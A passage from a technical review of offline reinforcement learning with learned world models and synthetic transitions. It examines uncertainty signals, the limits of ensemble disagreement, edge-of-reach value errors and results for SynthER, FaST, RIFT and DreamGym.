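All three signals rise when a lot is moving in the scene, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each by m, the typical change in the code from one frame to the next. A signal of 0.2 becomes 0.5 if m is 0.4, and 4 if m is 0.05.

They compared the normalised signals with the accuracy of predicted videos on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. Accuracy was measured as the improvement over repeating the last frame. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with it, so a high signal usually meant a poor prediction. They also calculated AUROCs by task:

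| Signal | Ignored actions | Scene divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance across seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, not normalised | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Scene motion m alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone detected divergence almost as well as the best signal. This probably follows from the definition of divergence, which compares the model's prediction with repeating the last frame. Repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little in the scene moves, and the normalised signals are also large in those scenes because they are divided by scene motion. The signals add more over motion alone in detecting ignored actions, where motion alone has an AUROC of 0.803.

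Hansen and Wang take the agreement between the three signals as evidence that the signals detect something real. But all three come from the same network and are divided by the same m, so some agreement would be expected anyway.

The distance to the nearest training examples did contain useful information, but it was considerably worse than the model's own signals at predicting divergence.

### Why several models can agree on an error

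A common detector for forward models trains several networks f₁, …, f_M on the same data and measures how much they disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the formula

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

where μ is the average prediction. The networks start from different random weights and often see the data in a different order, so they should differ where the data don't determine the answer.

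Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share. Each prediction is the true value plus a common bias b and an individual error e_m. Subtracting the average prediction cancels b, so only the individual errors affect the disagreement u. For example, if five networks trained on small pendulum swings all extrapolate along nearly the same straight line, they might predict accelerations between −17.3 and −17.9 at 2 radians. The true acceleration is −8.9, so the squared error would be about 76, but the disagreement would be below 0.1.

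*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found such a bias in networks that predict the outcomes of particle collisions. The networks were too limited to fit the function. Averaging several of them did not remove the bias, but making them more expressive reduced it substantially. In *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of uncertainty estimates, an ensemble also had low estimated uncertainty in a region where its average prediction was clearly wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated ensemble members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

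Ensemble members that share layers are even less independent. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a robotic world model whose ensemble members shared most of their network. Training the members separately made the uncertainty estimates about twice as good, but after 100 predicted steps they were still 5.2 times too small. Intervals that should have contained the true value 68% of the time contained it 15% of the time. Estimates that are too small can still be useful for ranking predictions, but a fixed threshold on them would accept far too many inaccurate predictions.

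### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, use a diffusion model to detect unfamiliar actions and states. For an action a in state s, they add noise, denoise it in a single step and measure the reconstruction error:

E(s, a) = ‖a − D(a + σε; σ, s)‖

Here D is a denoiser trained on the recorded actions, and ε is standard Gaussian noise. The action counts as unfamiliar if the error E exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the recorded data. A second diffusion model checks states in the same way.

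This works even when the data contain several distinct behaviours. If the recorded actions in some state are all near −1 or 1, the denoiser will usually turn a noisy 0 into something near −1 or 1, so the reconstruction error will be about 1. Under a single Gaussian fitted to the same actions, 0 would have the highest probability density.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared their diffusion model with an ensemble of forward models, the variation in one network's predictions when random units are switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), and the reconstruction error of a conditional VAE, on a task where an agent moves along a line. The diffusion model separated recorded from unrecorded state-action pairs best. The ensemble often classified unrecorded pairs as familiar. The researchers attribute this to its failure to distinguish noise in the data from lack of knowledge.

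A simpler explanation for the ensemble's low disagreement may be that its members' predictions were correct. If each action just adds a step to the position, the dynamics are linear, and networks can often extrapolate them correctly. Disagreement would then have been a good guide to which predictions to trust, even though it failed to identify transitions outside the data distribution.

The diffusion detector can fail in the opposite way. It checks the action and the state separately, so it accepts a familiar next state even if that state doesn't follow from s and a. Wang, Zhou and colleagues apply the state detector to next states from a forward model and list that model's accuracy as a limitation.

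Checking whole transitions by a denoiser's reconstruction error would help only if the denoiser were independent of the generator. A diffusion model's sampling ends at a point that its own denoiser barely changes, so a finished sample will usually have a small reconstruction error even if it violates the dynamics. A separately trained forward model is a better check on the next state s', although it can make the same mistakes as the generator in regions without data.

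### Adding data where the model fails

Hansen and Wang used two methods to make their model's training data include more of the state-action space, for both the training tasks and new ones.

The simpler method changes only how often each task appears in training. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%, so sampling all tasks equally made examples from the smallest about 14 times as frequent. After 30,000 additional training steps for each part of the model, the accuracy of predicted videos rose by 0.88 decibels and the action-shuffling ratio by 0.29. Most of the gain in the ratio came from the resampling rather than the additional training. The ratio rose by only 0.02 in a variant that used equal sampling for the encoder and decoder but trained the part that predicts the next code for the same number of additional steps with the old sampling.

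The model was finetuned on 50 trajectories from each of the ten new tasks, collected in several ways. In the curiosity method, a planner used the model to predict candidate trajectories and ran the one with the highest round-trip residual, to collect data where the model seemed likely to fail. The last column shows the average score, from 0 to 1, of a planner using the finetuned model. A random policy scored 0.118.

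| New data | Video accuracy (decibels above repeating a frame) | Round-trip residual | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 3.77 | 0.276 |
| Zero actions | 0.66 | 1.49 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.66 | 1.20 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 3.00 | 1.14 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 2.84 | 1.13 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 3.89 | 1.00 | 0.362 |
| All combined | 4.02 | 0.98 | 0.390 |

Most of the improvement in video accuracy came from finetuning the encoder and decoder. With random actions, finetuning only the dynamics left accuracy at −11.29 decibels, while finetuning the encoder and decoder too raised it to 2.66. The model had mainly failed to represent the unfamiliar scenes, so improving the dynamics alone helped little.

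Using curiosity to target the model's weak points gave only a modest advantage over random actions. On test videos from the expert policy, accuracy was 2.66 decibels with curiosity and 1.74 with random actions. On videos of human play, random actions did slightly better, at 3.59 against 3.35. Curiosity had a clearer advantage in the planning scores, but each score is an average over three episodes per task.

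A lower residual also didn't ensure better planning. Finetuning on zero actions more than halved the residual but reduced the planning score from 0.276 to 0.163. The planner begins its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions. If that policy was also finetuned, it would have learned to do nothing, so the drop in score may have little to do with the accuracy of the predicted videos.

### Coverage or structure

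Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is "inherently a data coverage issue". In four tasks for which they mapped the visited states, the round-trip residual was highest in rarely visited regions, especially at the edges. Resampling and new data both reduced errors. Better coverage therefore helps, but all the experiments used the same architecture, so a different one might have helped as much. The number of training frames per task was a poor predictor of failure, but this is weak evidence against the coverage claim because a long recording can contain thousands of nearly identical frames.

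Changes to the model can reduce errors without new data. Bhosale and colleagues added a training penalty for overly smooth scores, and the share of hallucinated images fell by up to about a quarter. In the simulated sweeping task of Pitis and colleagues, spreading the generated box positions more evenly helped only when the dynamics model had the correct structure.

Poor coverage is a particularly weak explanation for blends at a jump. The dynamics never produce a cart that stops dead at the wall, so no recording can contain one. Aithal and colleagues covered three peaks densely with 50,000 points, and their model still generated samples between them. More data reduced the number of blends, but so did sampling with the exact score, which needed no new data.

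Whether the data cover a region also depends on the model. Suppose the data include every pairing of position and shift for each of two independent carts. The data are then complete for a model that treats the carts separately, but may contain only a small fraction of the combinations that an unrestricted model has to learn. However, a model's structure can't replace missing data about the physics. If the two carts share a track but never collided in the recordings, a model that lets them interact only on contact still needs collision data to learn how they bounce.

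## What distant transitions do to the policy trained on them

A wrong next state affects a policy mainly through its value. Most offline learning algorithms estimate a value function V(s), the discounted reward that the policy will collect from state s onwards. For each transition they compute a target

y = r + γV(s')

and move the estimated value of taking action a in state s towards it. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the target itself contains an estimate.

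### From a wrong next state to a wrong value

Suppose the generator produces r̂ and ŝ' where the simulator would return r and s', and let ε be the distance between ŝ' and s'. If V has Lipschitz constant L_V, then V(ŝ') and V(s') differ by at most L_V ε, so

error in the target ≤ |r̂ − r| + γ L_V ε

If the reward is correct and γ = 0.99, L_V = 10 and ε = 0.05, the target is off by at most 0.495. This error is small compared with the value of a walker moving at 2 metres per second, which is about 300 because the walker earns about 3 per step.

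But the wrong value then enters the targets of the transitions that lead to that state. If every update has the same upward bias, the total error e settles at 49.5, the solution of e = 0.495 + 0.99e. That is about a sixth of the walker's value.

Target errors seldom all have the same sign, and a network trained with squared error learns the average target of similar transitions, so positive and negative errors partly cancel. A rare but large error still shifts that average in proportion to its frequency. If one transition in a hundred has a target that is 50 too high and the others are exact, the average target is 0.5 too high.

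The bound also depends on where in the state space the error occurs. The walker's episode ends when its torso drops below 0.8 metres. If the true next height is 0.81 metres and the walker could still recover, but the model generates 0.79 and an end-of-episode flag, the target loses all future reward. That two-centimetre error adds only 0.0004 to the sum of squared errors. A much larger error in the speed of a foot in mid-air might hardly change the value.

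### Selecting favourable errors

Policy optimisation turns random errors into overestimates. Suppose ten actions are all worth 100, and the estimate for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. The estimates are right on average, but a policy that chooses the action with the highest estimate will choose one estimated at about 107.7. The overestimate then enters the targets for earlier states.

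Errors in a dynamics model can mislead a policy in the same way, and researchers call this model exploitation. Suppose the cart's reward grows with its position, a wall stands at 10, and no recorded transition touches the wall. A model that continues s' = s + a past 10 predicts higher rewards beyond the wall, so the best policy under this model pushes the cart against the wall forever. A model with the opposite error, an imaginary wall at 8, would only make the policy miss some reward. An online agent could discover either error by trying the relevant actions, but an offline agent can't try them.

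MOPO, a method from 2020, trains the policy on short rollouts of a learned forward model and lowers the reward where the model seems uncertain. In general form, such methods replace the predicted reward with

r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, u is typically based on the disagreement within an ensemble of models. The penalty therefore can't remove an error that all the models share, and it may discourage a correct prediction on which they happen to disagree.

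### Failure with perfect dynamics

If model errors were the only problem, a perfect model would need no penalty and should give the best policy. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and changing nothing else. The penalty then disappears because the true dynamics have no uncertainty. All methods that rely on such penalties become the same algorithm, so one set of runs covers them all.

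The scores in the table are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. MOBILE is a recent method of this type, and RAVL is the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
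| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average of nine datasets | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

The cause is the length of the rollouts. To limit accumulated error, these methods start each rollout from a recorded state and stop after k steps. Suppose the recorded cart positions run from 0 to 10 metres, each action moves the cart by at most one metre, and k is 3. The cart can reach 13 metres, but it can pass 12 only on the last step. A position of 12.5 metres can therefore appear in the data as a next state s' but never as a transition's starting state s.

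Some policy can reach such states at step k, but no policy can reach them earlier. Sims and colleagues call them edge-of-reach states. The algorithm uses V(12.5) in its targets but never trains it, which they describe as "bootstrapping from the void". If the network's initial guess there is too high, the policy moves towards 12.5 and the high value spreads to the states before it. Training never corrects the guess because no transition starts at 12.5.

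The same failure occurred with a point moving in a plane, where s' = s + a exactly and rollouts stopped after 10 steps instead of 30. Returns improved for the first 25 rounds of training. Then the policy began to favor untried states and actions, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states and the returns collapsed. Correcting the values of only those states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled during training, solved the problem.

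The rewards on the walker data also support this explanation. Wrong rewards would have had to be around 100 million to produce the estimated values, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10.

RAVL trains N value networks and uses the lowest of their predictions in the target:

Qⁿ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qⁱ(s', π(s'))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and π(s') is the action the current policy would take in the next state, s'. The networks tend to agree on states they were trained on and disagree on those at the edge, so taking the minimum of their values mainly lowers the values of untrained states. Sims and colleagues found that the older uncertainty penalties correlate with this disagreement, and concluded that the penalties had been solving the edge-of-reach problem by accident.

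Switching to the true dynamics removed MOBILE's penalty as well as its model errors, so the collapse doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. RAVL's protection doesn't depend on model uncertainty, and its average score rose by 2.2 points with perfect dynamics. The learned models were apparently already so accurate on these benchmarks that there was little to gain. Sims and colleagues acknowledge this and expect model errors to matter more elsewhere.

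### Correct transitions that lead nowhere

SynthER generates single transitions rather than rollouts, but it can leave a similar gap if a generated transition ends where no other transition begins. The generated cart transition (14, 0.5, 14.5) obeys the dynamics exactly, but if no transition starts near 14.5, V(14.5) is only extrapolated by the network. If that value is 20 too high, the target at 14 is 19.8 too high.

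Recorded transitions mostly avoid this problem, because each step starts in the state where the previous one ended. SynthER doesn't guarantee that any transition will start near the state where a distant transition ends. Other generated transitions usually will if that state lies in a small gap in the data, but they may not if it lies outside the recorded range.

The collapse that Sims and colleagues observed also involved a feedback loop that offline SynthER lacks. In their experiments, the policy kept generating new rollouts and steered them towards states with overestimated values. Offline SynthER fixes its dataset before policy training begins, so the policy can't add transitions that lead to such states.

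The learning algorithms also offer some protection. TD3+BC keeps the policy's actions close to those in the dataset, and IQL learns its values without evaluating actions outside it. If the dataset is synthetic, however, its actions are themselves generated, so these algorithms give little protection against a misleading generated state-action pair.

A simple check that needs no simulator would be to measure how far each generated next state lies from the nearest generated starting state, and compare this with the same distance in real data. This would identify transitions whose targets depend on guesses, even when the transitions themselves are correct.

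### Do distant samples explain SynthER's gains?

Lu and colleagues first replaced entire datasets with 5 million transitions generated by SynthER. On the locomotion datasets, TD3+BC averaged 60.0 with generated data and 59.0 with real data, and IQL averaged 63.7 and 62.1. EDAC, which penalises actions whose value estimates differ across several networks, averaged 92.6 and 92.9. A policy could therefore learn about as well from the generated data as from the real data, but the new transitions did little to raise scores.

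The gains were much larger when real data were scarce. Using 3% of the walker's medium-expert dataset, or about 60,000 transitions, SynthER brought returns close to those from the full two million. On the walker's medium-replay dataset, the benefit of generating more data levelled off at about 5 million samples.

Generated data also helped TD3+BC use larger networks. When Lu and colleagues gave its policy and value networks about six times as many parameters, its average score was 65.9 with SynthER's data and 59.5 with real data. IQL and EDAC did not benefit from larger networks.

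None of these experiments separates distant samples from close ones. The near-original returns from 3% of the data are consistent with SynthER filling gaps well, but the gaps were mostly small because Lu and colleagues again removed single transitions at random. The larger networks may have needed many slightly different examples to avoid overfitting, whether those examples were close to the original data or far from it. EDAC's average in the maze tasks rose from 82.6 to 102.9, and Lu and colleagues suggest this was because the extra data reduced overfitting and made training more stable.

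The comparison with additive noise is also inconclusive, because SynthER's samples were both further from the data and more accurate than the noisy ones. Either difference could explain why training on SynthER's samples produced better policies.

One could test the role of distance by sorting 5 million generated transitions by their distance from the data and training separate policies on the nearest million, the furthest million and a random million. The furthest group should match the others in reward and gait phase, since it might otherwise contain mostly falls. If policies trained on the nearest million did as well as those trained on the random million, distant transitions would not be necessary for the gains.

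### Similar returns without out-of-range starting states

FaST, the generator of Campa and colleagues, comes close to testing one part of this question, because none of its transitions can start out of range. The researchers trained policies on a million transitions from each generator, with these average scores over nine locomotion datasets:

| Learning algorithm | Real data | SynthER | FaST |
|---|---|---|---|
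| TD3+BC | 75.4 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| IQL | 75.1 | 76.2 | 79.5 |

FaST performed as well as SynthER or slightly better, so matching SynthER did not require starting states outside the observed range. This is unsurprising if SynthER mostly generates new samples from the behaviour distribution, which rarely fall outside that range.

The result is not evidence about gaps and new combinations, since FaST can produce both. FaST computes the next state by adding a predicted change to the starting state, so next states have no strict limit. If the starting state is near the edge of the range, the next state can fall just outside the range, where FaST will never generate a starting state.

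A more serious limitation is that Campa and colleagues trained both generators on full datasets, where SynthER had little advantage over real data. Repeating the comparison with 3% of the data would be more informative, because FaST should fall behind SynthER there if distant states contribute to SynthER's large gains on small datasets.

FaST gained more from choosing better actions than from adding ordinary samples. For each generated state, Campa and colleagues drew ten actions and kept the one with the highest estimated advantage, which is the value of the action minus the value of the state. The model then predicted the next state and reward for that action. Policies trained on these transitions beat those trained on real data in 11 of 12 comparisons on medium and medium-replay datasets, and the average gain across all 12 was 8.9 points. The starting states came from the same distribution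 as before, so the gain came from the changed actions and their outcomes.

Choosing the best of ten estimates can also select for errors, as in the example with ten equal actions, so a generated transition can follow the dynamics and still teach the policy a poor action. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset, the method lowered TD3+BC's score from 88.6 with real data to 65.8, and IQL's from 93.1 to 71.2. Keeping only the generated transitions with the highest estimated advantages gave similarly poor results. Campa and colleagues therefore blame the advantage estimates, which they suspect are misleading when a dataset mixes a mediocre policy with an expert one.

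### Large errors with large gains

Inaccurate transitions can also help. In *RIFT*, Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2026) studied robots whose dynamics had changed because gravity was halved or a body part was altered. They had about a million transitions from the original robot but only 5,000 from the changed one. Their method generates new transitions for the changed robot.

1. Train a variational autoencoder on both datasets, so that each triple (s, a, s') becomes a short code z.

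2. Take the 20% of the original robot's transitions with the lowest rewards and the 20% with the highest. Pair the two groups so that the total squared distance between paired codes is as small as possible.

3. Fit a linear rule, with a constant term, that predicts the change in code and reward from the low member of each pair to the high one.

4. Apply this rule to low-reward transitions of the new robot and decode the results into new transitions.

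Won and colleagues checked the generated transitions by setting the simulator to each generated state, applying the generated action and comparing the simulator's outcome with the generated one. They divided the next-state error by the typical change in one real step, so an error of 1 is as large as an ordinary step. Replaying real transitions gave errors of at most 0.05, so the reset caused little error. The table lists the errors with the policies' scores, from smallest error to largest. The baseline is IQL without the synthetic transitions.

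| Robot and change | Next-state error | Baseline | RIFT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, body | 0.08 | 22.8 | 57.9 | 35.1 |
| HalfCheetah, gravity | 0.11 | 42.0 | 47.3 | 5.3 |
| Ant, body | 0.29 | 76.9 | 76.2 | −0.7 |
| Ant, gravity | 0.57 | 29.8 | 40.8 | 11.0 |
| Hopper, body | 0.60 | 55.5 | 69.4 | 13.9 |
| Hopper, gravity | 1.46 | 52.7 | 60.4 | 7.7 |
| Walker, body | 2.20 | 49.2 | 52.8 | 3.6 |
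| Walker, gravity | 7.07 | 30.6 | 46.5 | 15.9 |

Won and colleagues conclude that next-step accuracy doesn't predict gains, and the rank correlation between low error and high gain in this table is only 0.02. The walker under reduced gravity had by far the largest error, seven times that of an ordinary step, but the second-largest gain, while the four-legged Ant with an altered body had a fairly small error and no gain. With only eight settings and noisy scores, however, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

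They also compared RIFT with two simple ways of mixing recorded transitions. Mixup takes a weighted average of two examples, and SMOTE places a new point between an example and one of its near neighbours. Each method could add at most 1,000 transitions. The scores below are averages over the eight settings, and those for Mixup and SMOTE come from the better of two versions. The last column shows the reward the simulator returned for the generated actions, where 0 is the average of the low-reward group and 1 is the average of the high-reward group.

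| Method | Score | Reward in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic data | 44.9 | |
| Mixup | 46.5 | 0.57 |
| SMOTE | 49.3 | 0.55 |
| RIFT | 56.4 | 0.93 |

RIFT's actions did earn high rewards from the generated states, which may have mattered more than exact next states. But high reward alone doesn't explain the gain, because repeating the new robot's real high-reward transitions raised the average score only to 48.1. Learning the rule from the new robot's data instead of the original's gave 53.0. Won and colleagues tabulate next-state errors only for RIFT, so it is unclear whether its transitions were also more accurate than Mixup's and SMOTE's.

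The large errors may have done little damage partly because synthetic transitions made up at most a sixth of the new robot's data, and the real transitions could correct the values. SynthER's offline experiments replaced all the real data, so there were no real transitions to make that correction. When Lu and colleagues did this for HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset with a variational autoencoder instead of their diffusion model, TD3+BC scored 27.1, compared with 44.8 on real data and 45.9 on SynthER's. A poor generator can therefore lower the policy's score, but they did not measure the autoencoder's dynamics error, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from wrong next states.

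Some next-state errors may also have had little effect on the value. A more relevant measure would be the error in the learning target,

|r̂ + γV(ŝ') − r − γV(s')|

with V trained on a large set of real transitions. It would count the two-centimetre error that ends an episode as serious and largely ignore errors that don't affect future reward. Comparing it with the gains in the eight settings would show whether accuracy is really unrelated to usefulness or whether ordinary next-state error measures the wrong thing.

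### When exact states may be unnecessary

The case for tolerating inexact states is strongest when much of the state is irrelevant to the task. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a system in which a language model replaces the environment for training agents that browse the web or use software tools. DreamGym is based on the idea that training needs transitions that are diverse, informative and "causally grounded", meaning that the outcomes follow from the agent's actions, but doesn't need a perfectly realistic environment.

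DreamGym represents states as short text descriptions. For a shopping site, the state is a list of the elements on the page without the underlying code. A wrong page header would not affect an agent trying to buy something, but the model must still predict that an invalid action fails. To keep its predictions consistent, the model receives the task, the episode history and similar past transitions, and it reasons in words before predicting the next state. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise, so an error in a state matters only if it changes which actions lead to success.

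Chen and colleagues report that agents trained only on synthetic transitions matched agents trained with standard methods in the real environment. They also report that agents trained first on synthetic transitions and then in the real environment did over 40% better than agents trained there from scratch, while using less than a tenth of the real data. Training in the real environment gives an agent a chance to unlearn errors from the synthetic stage, which a purely offline policy never gets.

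The walker's state allows far fewer such errors, because it already omits the horizontal position and all 17 of its numbers help determine how the robot moves. A small error in one of them can change whether a foot touches the floor in the next step.
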